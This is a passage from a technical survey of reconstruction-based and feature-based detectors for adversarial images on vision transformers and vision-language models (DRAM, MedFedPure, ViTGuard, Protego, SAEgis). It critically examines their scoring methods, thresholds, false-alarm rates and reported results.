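The bound falls to zero as $L$ and $K$ grow, which cannot be right in general. If each record has a single entry that is A in 90% of normal cases and B in 10%, a perfect model assigns B a surprise of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ whenever the mask hides it, so the scores of B records settle well above the mean. A threshold between the mean and those scores flags 10% of normal records, however many masks the detector draws. The bound omits the variation between normal records, which $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ represents in the image case. It also gives no guarantee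 at the settings used in the experiments on tables. With nine levels, it cannot fall below 1.8 because $\gamma - \mu_0$ cannot usefully exceed $C$, and a probability is never more than 1 anyway.

### Mean or maximum over image patches

A detector can compute an error for each hidden image patch and then take the mean or keep only the largest. This choice is separate from whether it averages over masks.

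The mean reconstruction error suits a whole-image perturbation, which raises many errors slightly, but it dilutes a local change. If an adversarial patch covers four of 196 image patches and raises the error in each by 0.05, the mean rises by only about 0.001. The maximum can rise by the full 0.05, provided the affected area was not much easier to reconstruct than the rest. But the maximum of a clean image depends on its hardest image patch, perhaps a line of small print, and varies widely between images. A whole-image perturbation that adds 0.0004 to every error would raise the maximum by about the same amount, too little to detect against that variation.

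Intermediate scores are possible, such as the mean of the ten largest errors. Two recent detectors combine size and spread in other ways, though neither scores pixels. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, monitors selected internal features of a vision-language model. To select them, it multiplies each feature's highest activation in the image by the logarithm of one plus the number of image tokens where the feature is active. The logarithm keeps widespread activations from overwhelming strong local ones. *A Few Large Shifts* averages reconstruction errors over the layers of a classifier and gives more weight to cases where most of the error is in a few layers.

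Reconstruction error can be a weak signal when it is computed on features. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder on a network's intermediate features, and pairs the squared reconstruction error with a measure of how far the hidden representation is from its usual position. The attack also uses a variational autoencoder, so clean and altered features overlap heavily before detection. The SAEgis researchers tried the reconstruction error of their sparse autoencoder as a score, found negligible differences between clean and attacked images, and left it out of their comparison. Their autoencoder receives every activation it has to reproduce, so it may copy the attack along with the rest.

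### DRAM and the two-sample test

DRAM replaces the single threshold of step 7 with a statistical test. Tsai and colleagues collect the reconstruction errors of the images under suspicion and compare them with a second collection by a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each collection, let $F(t)$ be the share of errors no larger than $t$. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two curves,

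$$D = \max_t \left|F_{\text{reference}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right|.$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if both collections came from the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence that they came from different distributions.

With the false positive rate fixed at 0.2, DRAM detected an average of 82% of adversarial ImageNet images across eight attacks, with rates for individual attacks between 57% and 98%. The attacks targeted ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Only the detector was a transformer, so these figures do not measure how well DRAM protects a vision transformer.

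The comparison with other detectors is less impressive than it looks. Feature squeezing, which compares an image with simplified copies such as smoothed ones, caught under 3% of the images from every attack. Flagging 20% of all images at random would have caught 20% of the attacked ones. A rate so far below chance means that the attacked images scored lower than the clean ones, so the detector's score was reversed and it is not a useful baseline. The closest competitor applied the same statistical test as DRAM to the loss of a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated. It averaged 74%, about eight percentage points below DRAM.

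Tsai and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two samples in their test, so it is unclear what the 82% is a percentage of. They write of rejecting samples as adversarial, which suggests that they test each image separately. But an image gives only one error per mask. With a single error, $D$ depends only on that error's rank among the reference errors, and the test rejects unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. At a p-value threshold of 0.2, it would flag the top 10% and the bottom 10%, so half its false alarms would be images that are unusually easy to reconstruct. Using 50 masks per image would still produce false alarms. A clean picture of foliage has a high error under nearly every mask, so its 50 errors would differ clearly from a reference drawn from many pictures, and the test would reject it.

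Each verdict may instead concern a batch of images, and the published detection rates give some evidence for this. Tsai and colleagues also ran the test on the loss of a contrastive network, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture. All eight detection rates for this version lie within 0.0001 of a whole multiple of 1/196. The test set's 50,000 images fill 196 batches of 256, the last one only partly. Six of the eight rates for rotation prediction fit the same pattern. DRAM's own rates do not, and a trial on 196 single images would produce the same fractions, so the evidence is not conclusive. However, the paper's analysis of the losses does describe collecting them batch by batch.

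The difference matters because a batch is much easier to judge than a single image. In the earlier example, an attack that raised errors by 0.0004 against a standard deviation of 0.003 gave an AUC of only 0.54 for single images. But if someone attacks all 1,000 images in a batch this way, a test against a large clean reference at a p-value threshold of 0.2 raises the alarm about 90% of the time. The same test is useless against an attacker who submits one image among 999 clean ones, because that image can widen the gap $D$ by at most 0.001 and the alarm requires a gap of about 0.034. Even a correct batch alarm does not identify which images to hold back.

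Tsai and colleagues also write that they reject samples as adversarial if the p-value exceeds a threshold. This is backwards against a clean reference, since a high p-value means that the new errors look like the clean ones. The rule would make sense if the reference consisted of attacked images, but then the detector would need examples of attacks, and DRAM is meant to catch unseen ones. The sentence is most likely a slip. If attacked images have higher errors, as the paper's histograms show, the rule as written would flag fewer than 20% of them at this FPR, but the reported detection rates are all far higher. A reimplementation of DRAM would therefore need to flag low p-values.

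### MedFedPure and a fixed share of alarms

*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) uses a masked autoencoder to detect adversarial brain scans. The system is for hospitals that jointly train a tumour classifier without sharing patients' images. Each hospital runs the autoencoder on its own scans. Suspicious scans then go through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, before they are classified. Scans with a higher reconstruction error get more denoising steps.

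The detector's score is the mean error over all image patches, although its training loss covers only the hidden ones. If the detector hides 75% of a scan's patches during detection, as in training, a quarter of the patches in the score are visible ones that the decoder never learned to reproduce. If it hides nothing, the model receives every pixel and could copy the attack into its reconstruction. The formula for the score does not show which method the detector uses.

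Karami and colleagues rank the images in a dataset by score and flag a fixed share, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 18% for the brain scans, which they present as a way to avoid calibrating a threshold for each dataset. But the share flagged then doesn't depend on how many images are attacked. If a share $a$ of the images is attacked and the detector flags a share $\kappa$ of all images, the TPR cannot exceed $\kappa/a$, even if the score ranks every attacked image above every clean one. With half the images attacked, the maximum TPR is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the scans. With every image attacked, it falls to 5% and 18%.

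If scans are flagged by rank, a hospital that nobody is attacking would still send 18 of every 100 for cleaning, and whether a particular scan was among them would depend on the other scans in its batch. A scan that arrived alone could not be ranked. The hospital could instead compare new scores with stored scores from earlier clean scans, but this amounts to an ordinary threshold with an FPR of 18%.

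Karami and colleagues report the accuracy of the whole system but no TPR or FPR. Under a seven-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.015, accuracy on the brain scans was 87.33%, compared with 49.50% for pFedDef, the adversarially trained system their classifier builds on. On clean scans it was 97.67%, slightly below pFedDef's 98.33%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 14.28% to 77.98%.

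The ranking rule cannot explain these gains. On an evenly mixed CIFAR-10 test set, at most 10% of the attacked images reach the cleaning step, so cleaning can add at most 10 percentage points to accuracy under attack, but the reported gain is 64 points. On the scans, the maximum is 36 points and the reported gain is 38. Either the classifier was much more robust than pFedDef, or the experiments used a fixed threshold, which the paper mentions when describing the complete pipeline. The paper also gives two different accuracies for an L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 69.13% in the text and 51.43% in the table. The results are therefore little help in judging the masked autoencoder as a detector.

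### How many alarms are real

A TPR and an FPR become a prediction about alarms only with an estimate of how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of incoming images is attacked, and the detector has TPR $T$ and FPR $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If 100 of 100,000 images are attacked and DRAM's rates hold for single images, DRAM flags 82 of the attacked images and 19,980 clean ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms are real. The table compares DRAM with the detector from the earlier example, which had a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01.

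| Share of images attacked | Real alarms at TPR 0.82, FPR 0.2 | Real alarms at TPR 0.95, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 9% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the lower FPR. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by $T/F$, the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 4.1 for DRAM and 95 for the other detector. Raising DRAM's TPR to 1 would increase this ratio only to 5. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with DRAM's TPR would need an FPR of 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. Setting a threshold for that FPR takes about 12,000 held-out clean images, of which only about ten would score above it.

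Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is higher on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images than it would be where attacks are rare. The SAEgis paper reports precision on such balanced sets. In one test, the version of SAEgis that combines three layers had a precision of 98.9% and a TPR of 92%, which implies about one false alarm per 100 clean images. If the true FPR is 1%, precision would fall to about 8% when one image in 1,000 is attacked.

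An operator also cannot assume that the chosen FPR will hold on a different kind of image. In one test, SAEgis selected features and set the threshold for a 2% FPR on everyday pictures, then ran a single-layer version of the detector on medical images. Precision fell to 69.1% with a TPR of 92%, which means the detector flagged about 41 of the 100 clean medical images. The paper's plots show that the scores of clean images had shifted upwards, past the threshold.

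### What follows an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the image, but then every false alarm leaves a legitimate user without an answer. At an FPR of 0.2, a service would reject a fifth of its legitimate users' images, which is hard to justify unless attacks are very common or very damaging. A higher FPR is easier to accept if the system tries to repair the image and classifies it anyway.

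DRAM's repair step turns an attack method to the opposite purpose. It adds a small correction $\delta$ to the suspicious image $z$ and adjusts it step by step to lower the reconstruction error $E$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta E(z+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every change within $\epsilon$. This is PGD with the reconstruction error in place of the classifier's loss and the sign reversed. Tsai and colleagues print a plus sign in their update, which would raise the error, but their stated aim is to minimise it. The procedure leaves the target classifier unchanged and needs no label.

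Averaged over eight attacks, repair raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from about 2% to 24%. For a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, accuracy rose only from 22.5% to 25.5%. Both models still gave the wrong label to about three quarters of the attacked images after repair, although the images' reconstruction errors had moved back towards those of clean images. A repaired image can therefore pass the detector and still be misclassified, so a second check with the same score would not reveal a failed repair. The repair results cover only attacked images, so they don't show how much repair harms clean images after a false alarm.

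Dou and colleagues use the same kind of correction in AMRM-Pure, but apply it to every image without a detector. On CIFAR-10, the version with a masked autoencoder kept 40.5% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack on the purifier and classifier together, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. A version with a masking-based diffusion model, fine-tuned with the classifier's loss, reached 62.1%. The repeated optimisation is slow. On ImageNet, the masked-autoencoder version took 31.5 seconds with a batch size of 32.

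*Adversarial Masked Autoencoder Purifier with Defense Transferability* (Chen and Lu, 2025) presents MAEP, a masked autoencoder trained to clean an attacked image in a single pass. During training, the model receives half the patches of an attacked image and has to output the whole clean original, including clean versions of the patches it can see. In use, it receives the complete image and takes about 0.009 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Unlike DRAM, MAEP needs attacked images for training, so its autoencoder no longer represents clean data alone, and its reconstruction error would not work as a detection score in the same way.

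On CIFAR-10, MAEP raised a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 88.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.3%. A MAEP model trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet under a weaker attack. These numbers support Chen and Lu's description of DRAM's robust accuracy as far below that of the best defences, but their attacks were probably much easier than those of Dou and colleagues. Both papers tested DiffPure, an established diffusion-based purifier, on CIFAR-10 with the same L-infinity limit. Its accuracy under attack was about 87% in Chen and Lu's test and 42% in the test by Dou and colleagues. The classifiers differed in size, but a gap this wide suggests that Chen and Lu computed their attacks on the classifier without the purifier.

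Purifying every image lowers accuracy on clean ones, and a detector could reduce that loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, MAEP lowered clean accuracy from 81.7% to 73.7%. Accuracy on attacked images was higher, at 76.2%, perhaps because the model had learned to clean only attacked images. If only the images flagged by a detector with DRAM's rates were purified, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to how well purification worked, clean accuracy would recover to about 80%, because four fifths of the clean images would skip the purifier. Accuracy on attacked images would fall to about 62%, because the 18% that the detector missed would reach the classifier unchanged. Overall accuracy would be higher with the detector as long as fewer than about 32% of the images were attacked. However, an attacker who can submit many altered images needs the detector to miss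 only one.

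## Comparing the classifier's response to an image and to its reconstruction

Pixel error misses many subtle attacks, so Meng and Chen gave MagNet an additional detector that compares the classifier's outputs for an image and its reconstruction. ViTGuard, which Sun and colleagues built for vision transformers, makes a similar comparison inside the classifier. It fills in half the image with a masked autoencoder and bases its decision on how much the classifier's attention and CLS token representation change when the reconstruction replaces the original, without using the pixel error.

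### How ViTGuard works

For a 224-pixel image, the procedure has five steps.

1. Hide 98 of the 196 image patches, chosen at random.
2. Have a masked autoencoder trained only on clean images predict the hidden patches, and paste the predictions into the original image. The visible patches stay as they were.
3. Run the original and the reconstruction through the target classifier. At one chosen layer, record the CLS token's state and a vector that describes its attention to the image.
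4. Compute the L2 distance between the two attention vectors, and between the two CLS states.
5. Flag the image if either distance exceeds its threshold.

Both thresholds are set using clean images. Because either distance can flag an image as adversarial, two thresholds that each allow an FPR of 1% can together allow up to 2%. Each threshold therefore has to be a little stricter than it would be if used alone.

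The attention vector needs some preparation. By the later layers, a token no longer represents only the image patch it started from, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other patches. The attention weights of a late layer therefore don't show which parts of the picture the CLS token depends on. Attention rollout estimates this by following the weights back to the input. Let $W_l$ be the 197-by-197 matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, usually averaged over the 12 parallel attention computations. Each layer also adds a token's previous state to the result of attention, and rollout gives these two contributions equal weight:

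$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}.$$

The CLS token's row of $\tilde{A}_l$ contains 197 shares that sum to one. Each is an estimate of how much one input position contributed to the CLS token's state at layer $l$. The attention distance between an image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$ is $\|a_l(x)-a_l(x')\|_2$, where $a_l(x)$ is the CLS token's row for $x$.

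A model with only three tokens, CLS, P and Q, shows the arithmetic. In both of its layers, let the CLS row of $A$ be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the row of P (0, 0.75, 0.25) and the row of Q (0, 0.25, 0.75). After two layers, the CLS row of the rollout is

$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.3\,(0, 0.75, 0.25) + 0.1\,(0, 0.25, 0.75) = (0.36, 0.43, 0.21).$$

If the CLS token attended more to Q than to P by the same amount in the reconstruction, its row would be (0.36, 0.21, 0.43), and the attention distance would be 0.31.

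Rollout tracks how much weight each token receives, but it ignores the content of the value vectors and the small network that processes each token after attention. An attack could therefore change the information the CLS token receives without changing which tokens it comes from. The CLS state reflects the weights, the value vectors and the network, so the two distances can catch different attacks.

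### Why a faint perturbation shows up in the classifier

An attacked image and its reconstruction differ only in the hidden patches, by the residual $r' \approx r + d_M - J d_V$. It combines the clean residual $r$ with the perturbation's effects on the hidden patches ($d_M$) and on their prediction ($J d_V$). Let the matrix $G$ give the change in each value of the CLS state per unit change in each hidden pixel value. If the classifier responds roughly linearly, the two kinds of score are

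$$E = \frac{1}{N}\|r'\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{cls}} \approx \|G\,r'\|_2 .$$

Reconstruction error treats every direction of pixel change equally. The CLS distance is more sensitive to directions that strongly affect the classifier, and an attacker who has the classifier's weights looks for changes in those directions. The residual of a clean image comes mostly from texture that the autoencoder failed to predict, so there is no particular reason to expect it to point in those directions.

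A rough calculation shows that a perturbation can barely change the squared error and still be much larger than the clean residual along a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. Half of a 224-pixel colour image contains 75,264 values. If the clean residual is typically 0.05 per value, its L2 norm is about 13.7. Sun and colleagues' CW perturbations on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, had an L2 norm of 2.46 for ViT-16, and a random half of the image would contain about 1.74 of that. Adding a perturbation of this size to an unrelated residual raises the squared error by 1.6%, too little to stand out among clean images. But if the residual's values are independent, its typical size along any single direction is 0.05. A perturbation concentrated in one direction to which the classifier is sensitive would be about 35 times as large as the residual in that direction.

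Real residuals have structure and real perturbations spread across many directions, so the advantage is smaller in practice. It should also be smaller for transfer attacks, because the attacker optimises them for a different model's sensitive directions.

Other work also finds that attacks change what a vision transformer relies on. *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers* applies Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influence a label, and finds different maps for clean and attacked images. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) apply a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout to a photograph of an eagle. It highlights the bird's head and beak in the clean photograph, but edges in the attacked one. An operator does not have the clean original of an incoming image, so ViTGuard compares the image with its reconstruction instead.

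### One autoencoder, several scores

To test the detection score separately from the reconstruction model, Sun and colleagues computed several scores with the same masked autoencoder, using ViT-16 as the target classifier and images from Tiny-ImageNet. Besides pixel error and their own two distances, they tried MagNet's approach, which compares the classifier's output probabilities for an image and its reconstruction. They first divided the class scores by a constant, the temperature, set to 10, so that one near-certain class wouldn't hide changes in the others.

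The table gives the AUC of each score. The last column comes from the paper's comparison with older detectors on the same classifier and dataset. The detector in that column also compares output probabilities at temperature 10, but its reconstructions come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to restore images while another learns to recognise its output. Patch-Fool, an adversarial patch attack, here alters four image patches by any amount. SGM and TR are transfer attacks.

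| Attack | Pixel error | Output probabilities | Attention distance | CLS distance | Output probabilities with a GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.8994 | 0.8895 | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.9853 |
| CW | 0.6267 | 0.9460 | 0.9421 | 0.9892 | 0.9919 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.6678 | 0.8282 | 0.9941 | 0.7795 | 0.9710 |
| SGM | 0.8763 | 0.7242 | 0.9085 | 0.9627 | 0.9058 |
| TR | 0.9254 | 0.8432 | 0.9634 | 0.9934 | 0.9682 |

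With the masked autoencoder, the better of ViTGuard's two distances has the highest AUC for every attack. The gain over pixel error is largest under CW, where pixel error is weakest. It ranks a clean image above an attacked one in 37% of CW pairs, compared with about 1% for the CLS distance. This fits the calculation above, since CW keeps the total change small. Pixel error does better on PGD, but the PGD limit on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.06, about twice the common 8/255, and doubling the size of a perturbation quadruples the squared error it contributes.

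Averaging over more masks might have made pixel error a better detector, but probably not enough to close the gap on CW. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for clean and attacked images, raising the AUC from 0.6267 to 0.9892 requires the standard deviation to shrink about sevenfold, which averaging could achieve only if the choice of mask accounted for 98% of the variance. For Patch-Fool, the largest single-patch error might have been a fairer score than the mean, but Sun and colleagues don't report it.

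Looking only at the better of ViTGuard's two scores for each attack makes them seem more consistent than they are. The CLS distance does worse than comparing output probabilities on Patch-Fool, and the attention distance does slightly worse than that comparison on CW. An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the combined detector is the relevant one in practice. The AUC can also overstate how useful a detector is. On SGM, the CLS distance has an AUC of 0.9627, but the combined detector catches only 43% of attacked images at an FPR of 1%.

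With the same output-probability score, the GAN has a higher AUC than the masked autoencoder on all five attacks, and on CW its AUC is slightly higher than that of ViTGuard's CLS distance. This may be partly because the GAN restores the whole image while the masked autoencoder replaces only half. But for Patch-Fool the masked autoencoder ran twice to cover the whole image, and the GAN's AUC was still much higher, at 0.9710 against 0.8282. Sun and colleagues credit both the autoencoder and the internal features for ViTGuard's results, but this comparison suggests that the features contribute more. An obvious follow-up would be to compute the attention and CLS distances with the GAN's reconstructions, which the paper does not do.

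Reconstruction may be easier on Tiny-ImageNet photographs than on other images because they were enlarged from 64 to 224 pixels and contain little fine detail. If an attacker perturbs the enlarged image, the perturbation can vary from one pixel to the next in ways that an enlarged clean photograph does not. The same perturbation would be less conspicuous in photographs taken at full resolution, which contain natural detail of this kind.

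### Choosing a layer with attacked images

Sun and colleagues train ViTGuard's autoencoder and set its thresholds without attacked images, but they use FGSM images from a validation set to choose the layer. They compute the attention distance for these images at every layer, select the layer with the highest AUC, and use it for both distances and against all attacks. This procedure selected the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second of 12 layers for Tiny-ImageNet.

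FGSM images take little compute to produce, and choosing among 12 layers leaves little room to fit the detector to an attack. The choice still affects the results, however. On Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC for FGSM was similar at every layer, so small differences determined which layer was chosen. The layer chosen using FGSM images, the second, happened to be the best for CW as well, for which shallow layers generally worked better. For SGM, the attention distance worked better in the second to tenth layers than in the others. For Patch-Fool, it had an AUC near 1 at every layer except the first.

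Sun and colleagues find that the attention distance tends to do better on the CIFAR datasets and the CLS distance on Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute this to more complex relationships between patches in larger images, but the choice of layer could also account for some of the difference, because the detector used the last layer on CIFAR and the second layer on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Which patches to hide, and how many

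Random masks hide parts of both the object and its background. Sun and colleagues compared them with masks that hide only the foreground or only the background. They used DINO, another vision transformer, to locate the object. With ViT-16 and Tiny-ImageNet, random masks gave the highest AUC on all seven whole-image attacks they tested, and foreground masks gave the lowest. Against the CW attack, the attention distance had an AUC of 0.9421 with random masks, 0.8785 with the background hidden and 0.7456 with the foreground hidden. For the CLS distance, the AUCs were 0.9892, 0.9386 and 0.8800, in the same order.

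The result for foreground masks arises because the autoencoder has to infer a whole object from its surroundings, such as a dog from the lawn around it. Even for a clean image, the reconstruction may contain a different animal or none at all, which changes the classifier's response. The comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of the mask's position, because the masks also vary in size with the objects they cover.

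The masking ratio involves a similar tradeoff, since hiding more of the image removes more of the perturbation but also makes the reconstruction of a clean image less accurate. The table shows the AUC, rounded to three decimals, at three ratios, again for ViT-16 and Tiny-ImageNet. SE is another transfer attack.

| Attack | Attention: 25% hidden | 50% | 75% | CLS: 25% hidden | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
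| PGD | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| SGM | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.821 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| SE | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.847 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| TR | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

Hiding 25% of the image works about as well as hiding 50% in most cases. The main exception is the attention distance on PGD images. At 75%, the ratio He and colleagues chose for training encoders, the AUC of the attention distance falls by about 0.09 to 0.10 on the three transfer attacks. Sun and colleagues suggest a higher ratio when speed matters, since the encoder then processes fewer patches. That advice suits the CLS distance, whose AUC barely changes, but it would make detection with the attention distance much less accurate.

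A second pass through the autoencoder can reconstruct the other half of the image. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUC of the better distance by between 0.0001 and 0.007, which Sun and colleagues judged too small to justify a second pass for whole-image perturbations. The gain looks larger when measured in errors, since for PGD the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 0.8% to 0.1% with the attention distance and from 2.1% to 0.2% with the CLS distance.

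Sun and colleagues use two passes for adversarial patches but one for some other attacks. A single random mask that hides half the image leaves all four altered patches visible in about 6% of cases, and the reconstruction then contains the entire attack. An operator cannot choose the number of passes by attack type, because the type is unknown when an image arrives, so running two passes on every image is safer.

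### Other transformers and the cost of reconstruction

ViTGuard depends on attention to the CLS token, and some vision transformers treat that token differently. DeiT adds a second special token through which the model learns from another classifier during training. CaiT introduces the CLS token only in its later layers, after the image patches have exchanged information. Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard with both designs on Tiny-ImageNet and obtained the following AUCs, rounded to three decimals.

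| Attack | DeiT, attention | DeiT, CLS | CaiT, attention | CaiT, CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.872 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| SGM | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.709 | 0.981 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.901 |

The CLS distance works well on both DeiT and CaiT, but the attention distance is much weaker on CaiT. For these two models, the attention came from the last self-attention layer and the CLS state from the classification head, whereas for ViT-16 both came from the second layer. This difference in layers may explain why the CLS distance has an AUC of 0.998 for Patch-Fool on DeiT but only 0.78 on ViT-16. Both distances would need changes to work on models without a CLS token, such as Swin, or on image encoders that pass a grid of patch vectors to a language model.

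Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The masked autoencoder took 2.4 milliseconds per image on average, and the classifier, ViT-16, took 0.2. The classifier has to process both the image and its reconstruction, so the total rises from 0.2 to about 2.8 milliseconds, or 5.2 with two passes through the autoencoder.

A standard autoencoder of this size should need roughly 80% as much arithmetic as the classifier, because its encoder resembles ViT-Base but processes only half the patches, and its decoder has eight narrower layers. Much of the measured twelvefold difference may therefore come from how the software ran the two models, and better engineering could reduce the delay considerably.

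### Detection without reconstructing the image

The classifier's internal state varies widely across clean images, depending on what they show, which makes an attack hard to detect from that state alone. A reconstruction shows mostly the same content as the original image, so comparing the classifier's internal states for the two removes much of this variation.

Sun and colleagues tested two older detectors that use the classifier's response directly. One, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how an image's internal features are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbours. It was trained on examples of the same attack it had to detect. Even so, its AUC for ViT-16 on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.8311 for PGD, 0.6826 for CW and 0.6856 for Patch-Fool. ViTGuard did much better without training on the attacks, but LID is a weak baseline, and Sun and colleagues note that strong attacks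 had already defeated it on convolutional networks.

*A Few Large Shifts* works directly from the classifier's features and fits its detector only on clean images. The detector uses 80 small networks to check whether the features of different layers are consistent. Together, these networks have about a third as many parameters as the ViT-B/16 classifier they monitor. The detector outperformed LID on FGSM, PGD and CW with CIFAR-10, and on PGD and CW with CIFAR-100. However, the paper's LID results for CIFAR-10 (92.65, 82.89 and 67.90) exactly match those of Sun and colleagues, so they were probably copied. If so, the comparison is fair only to the extent that the two papers used the same classifier and attacks.

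#### Protego

Wu and colleagues' detector, Protego, passes the transformer's output for the CLS token to a single linear layer, which labels the image clean or attacked. This adds almost no computation, but training requires both clean and attacked images. On ImageNet, the AUC for ViT-B-16 ranged from 0.9791 for CW to 1 for FGSM. The abstract gives an AUC above 0.95 for all six attacks, but two results for ViT-B-32 are lower, at 0.9245 and 0.9311. Wu and colleagues report no TPR at a fixed FPR, and their results table includes only one other detector, LID.

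Some of the attacks used to test Protego were also weak. CW reduced the accuracy of ViT-B-16 only from 79.34% to 50.81%, whereas the version that Sun and colleagues used reduced their classifiers' accuracy to less than 1%. Protego's results therefore don't show that a linear layer can replace ViTGuard's reconstruction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector transfers poorly between models.

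The description of Protego's training doesn't make clear whether the linear layer was trained on each image's features separately or on the difference between an attacked image's features and those of its clean original. Wu and colleagues define the features of the noise as this difference, and in their discussion they describe the subtraction as part of the method. Both images are available during training, but a deployed detector has only the incoming one. If the layer was trained on the differences, its AUC could be much higher than anything it could achieve in use, a problem that doesn't arise if it was trained on each image separately. ViTGuard avoids this problem by estimating the missing clean image.

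#### Sliding-mask entropy

A detector can also hide parts of an image without filling them in. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at every position. Their score is the average entropy of the output,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big),$$

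where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$. The score is zero if the classifier is certain of its answer at every position, and reaches $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, if it always finds ten classes equally likely. A high score leads to an alarm.

The method requires no training but depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives the correct class 99% at every position and divides the remaining 1% evenly among nine others, the entropy is 0.11, above the default threshold of 0.1. The score also measures the classifier's uncertainty when part of the image is hidden, without subtracting its uncertainty about the full image, so an unattacked but ambiguous photograph can cause an alarm. Consistent with this, when Li and colleagues switched from a classifier with 96% accuracy to one with 80.8%, detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on JSMA,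 an attack that changes a few selected pixels.

Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet and VGG, both convolutional networks. They tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result, so the threshold depended on attacked images and the FPR was not fixed. With a 7-by-7 square, the detector caught 81% of images attacked with the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD without a random start, but the reported precision and TPR imply that it also flagged 56% of clean images. The implied FPR was 23% for PGD and 5% for JSMA.

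Iterative attacks are hard to detect with this method because they can make the classifier confident in the wrong label. The dark 7-by-7 square covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the perturbation remains and the classifier may stay confident. ViTGuard replaces half the image with plausible content, which removes more of the perturbation without adding a dark square that would affect the classifier.

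#### Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents SAEgis, which protects the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This model describes images in words, so an attack changes the description rather than a class label. SAEgis needs no CLS token and does not alter the image. A sparse autoencoder inside the model represents each image token's activations with at most 64 of 32,768 features. This limit encourages individual features to respond to specific patterns.

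To find patterns associated with attacks, the method compares feature scores averaged over clean images with those averaged over attacked ones, and selects the 256 features with the largest increase. For a new image, it counts how many of these are active per image token,

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{i,t}(x)>0\big],$$

where $T$ is the set of image tokens and $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. The detector flags images with a high count.

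The sparse autoencoder trains without attacked images, but selecting the features requires some. The main experiments used 100 attacked images and 800 clean ones. In one test, ten attacked images were enough for an F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) of about 80%. The threshold was set on clean images, with a target FPR of 2%.

A detector whose features were chosen using one attack can miss another. SAEgis selected its features using an older transfer attack and was then tested on natural photographs altered by a newer one. Features from the layer that passes image information to the language model caught only 35% of the attacked images, while features from the first layer of the image encoder caught 91%. Averaging the counts from three layers raised this to 99%.

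In the same paper, the sparse features improved precision mainly when the kind of image changed between setup and testing. A simpler detector compares a model's ordinary activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. With three layers and the same kind of images for setup and testing, its average precision was 97.6%, compared with 97.7% for SAEgis. When the kind of image changed, its precision fell to 71.4%, compared with 93.1% for SAEgis. Even with three layers, SAEgis sometimes missed its target FPR, as the single-layer version did on medical images. In one test, with setup on medical images and testing on natural photographs, SAEgis caught every attacked image, but its precision of 81.9% implies that it also flagged about 22% of the clean ones.

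## What the detectors assume about clean data

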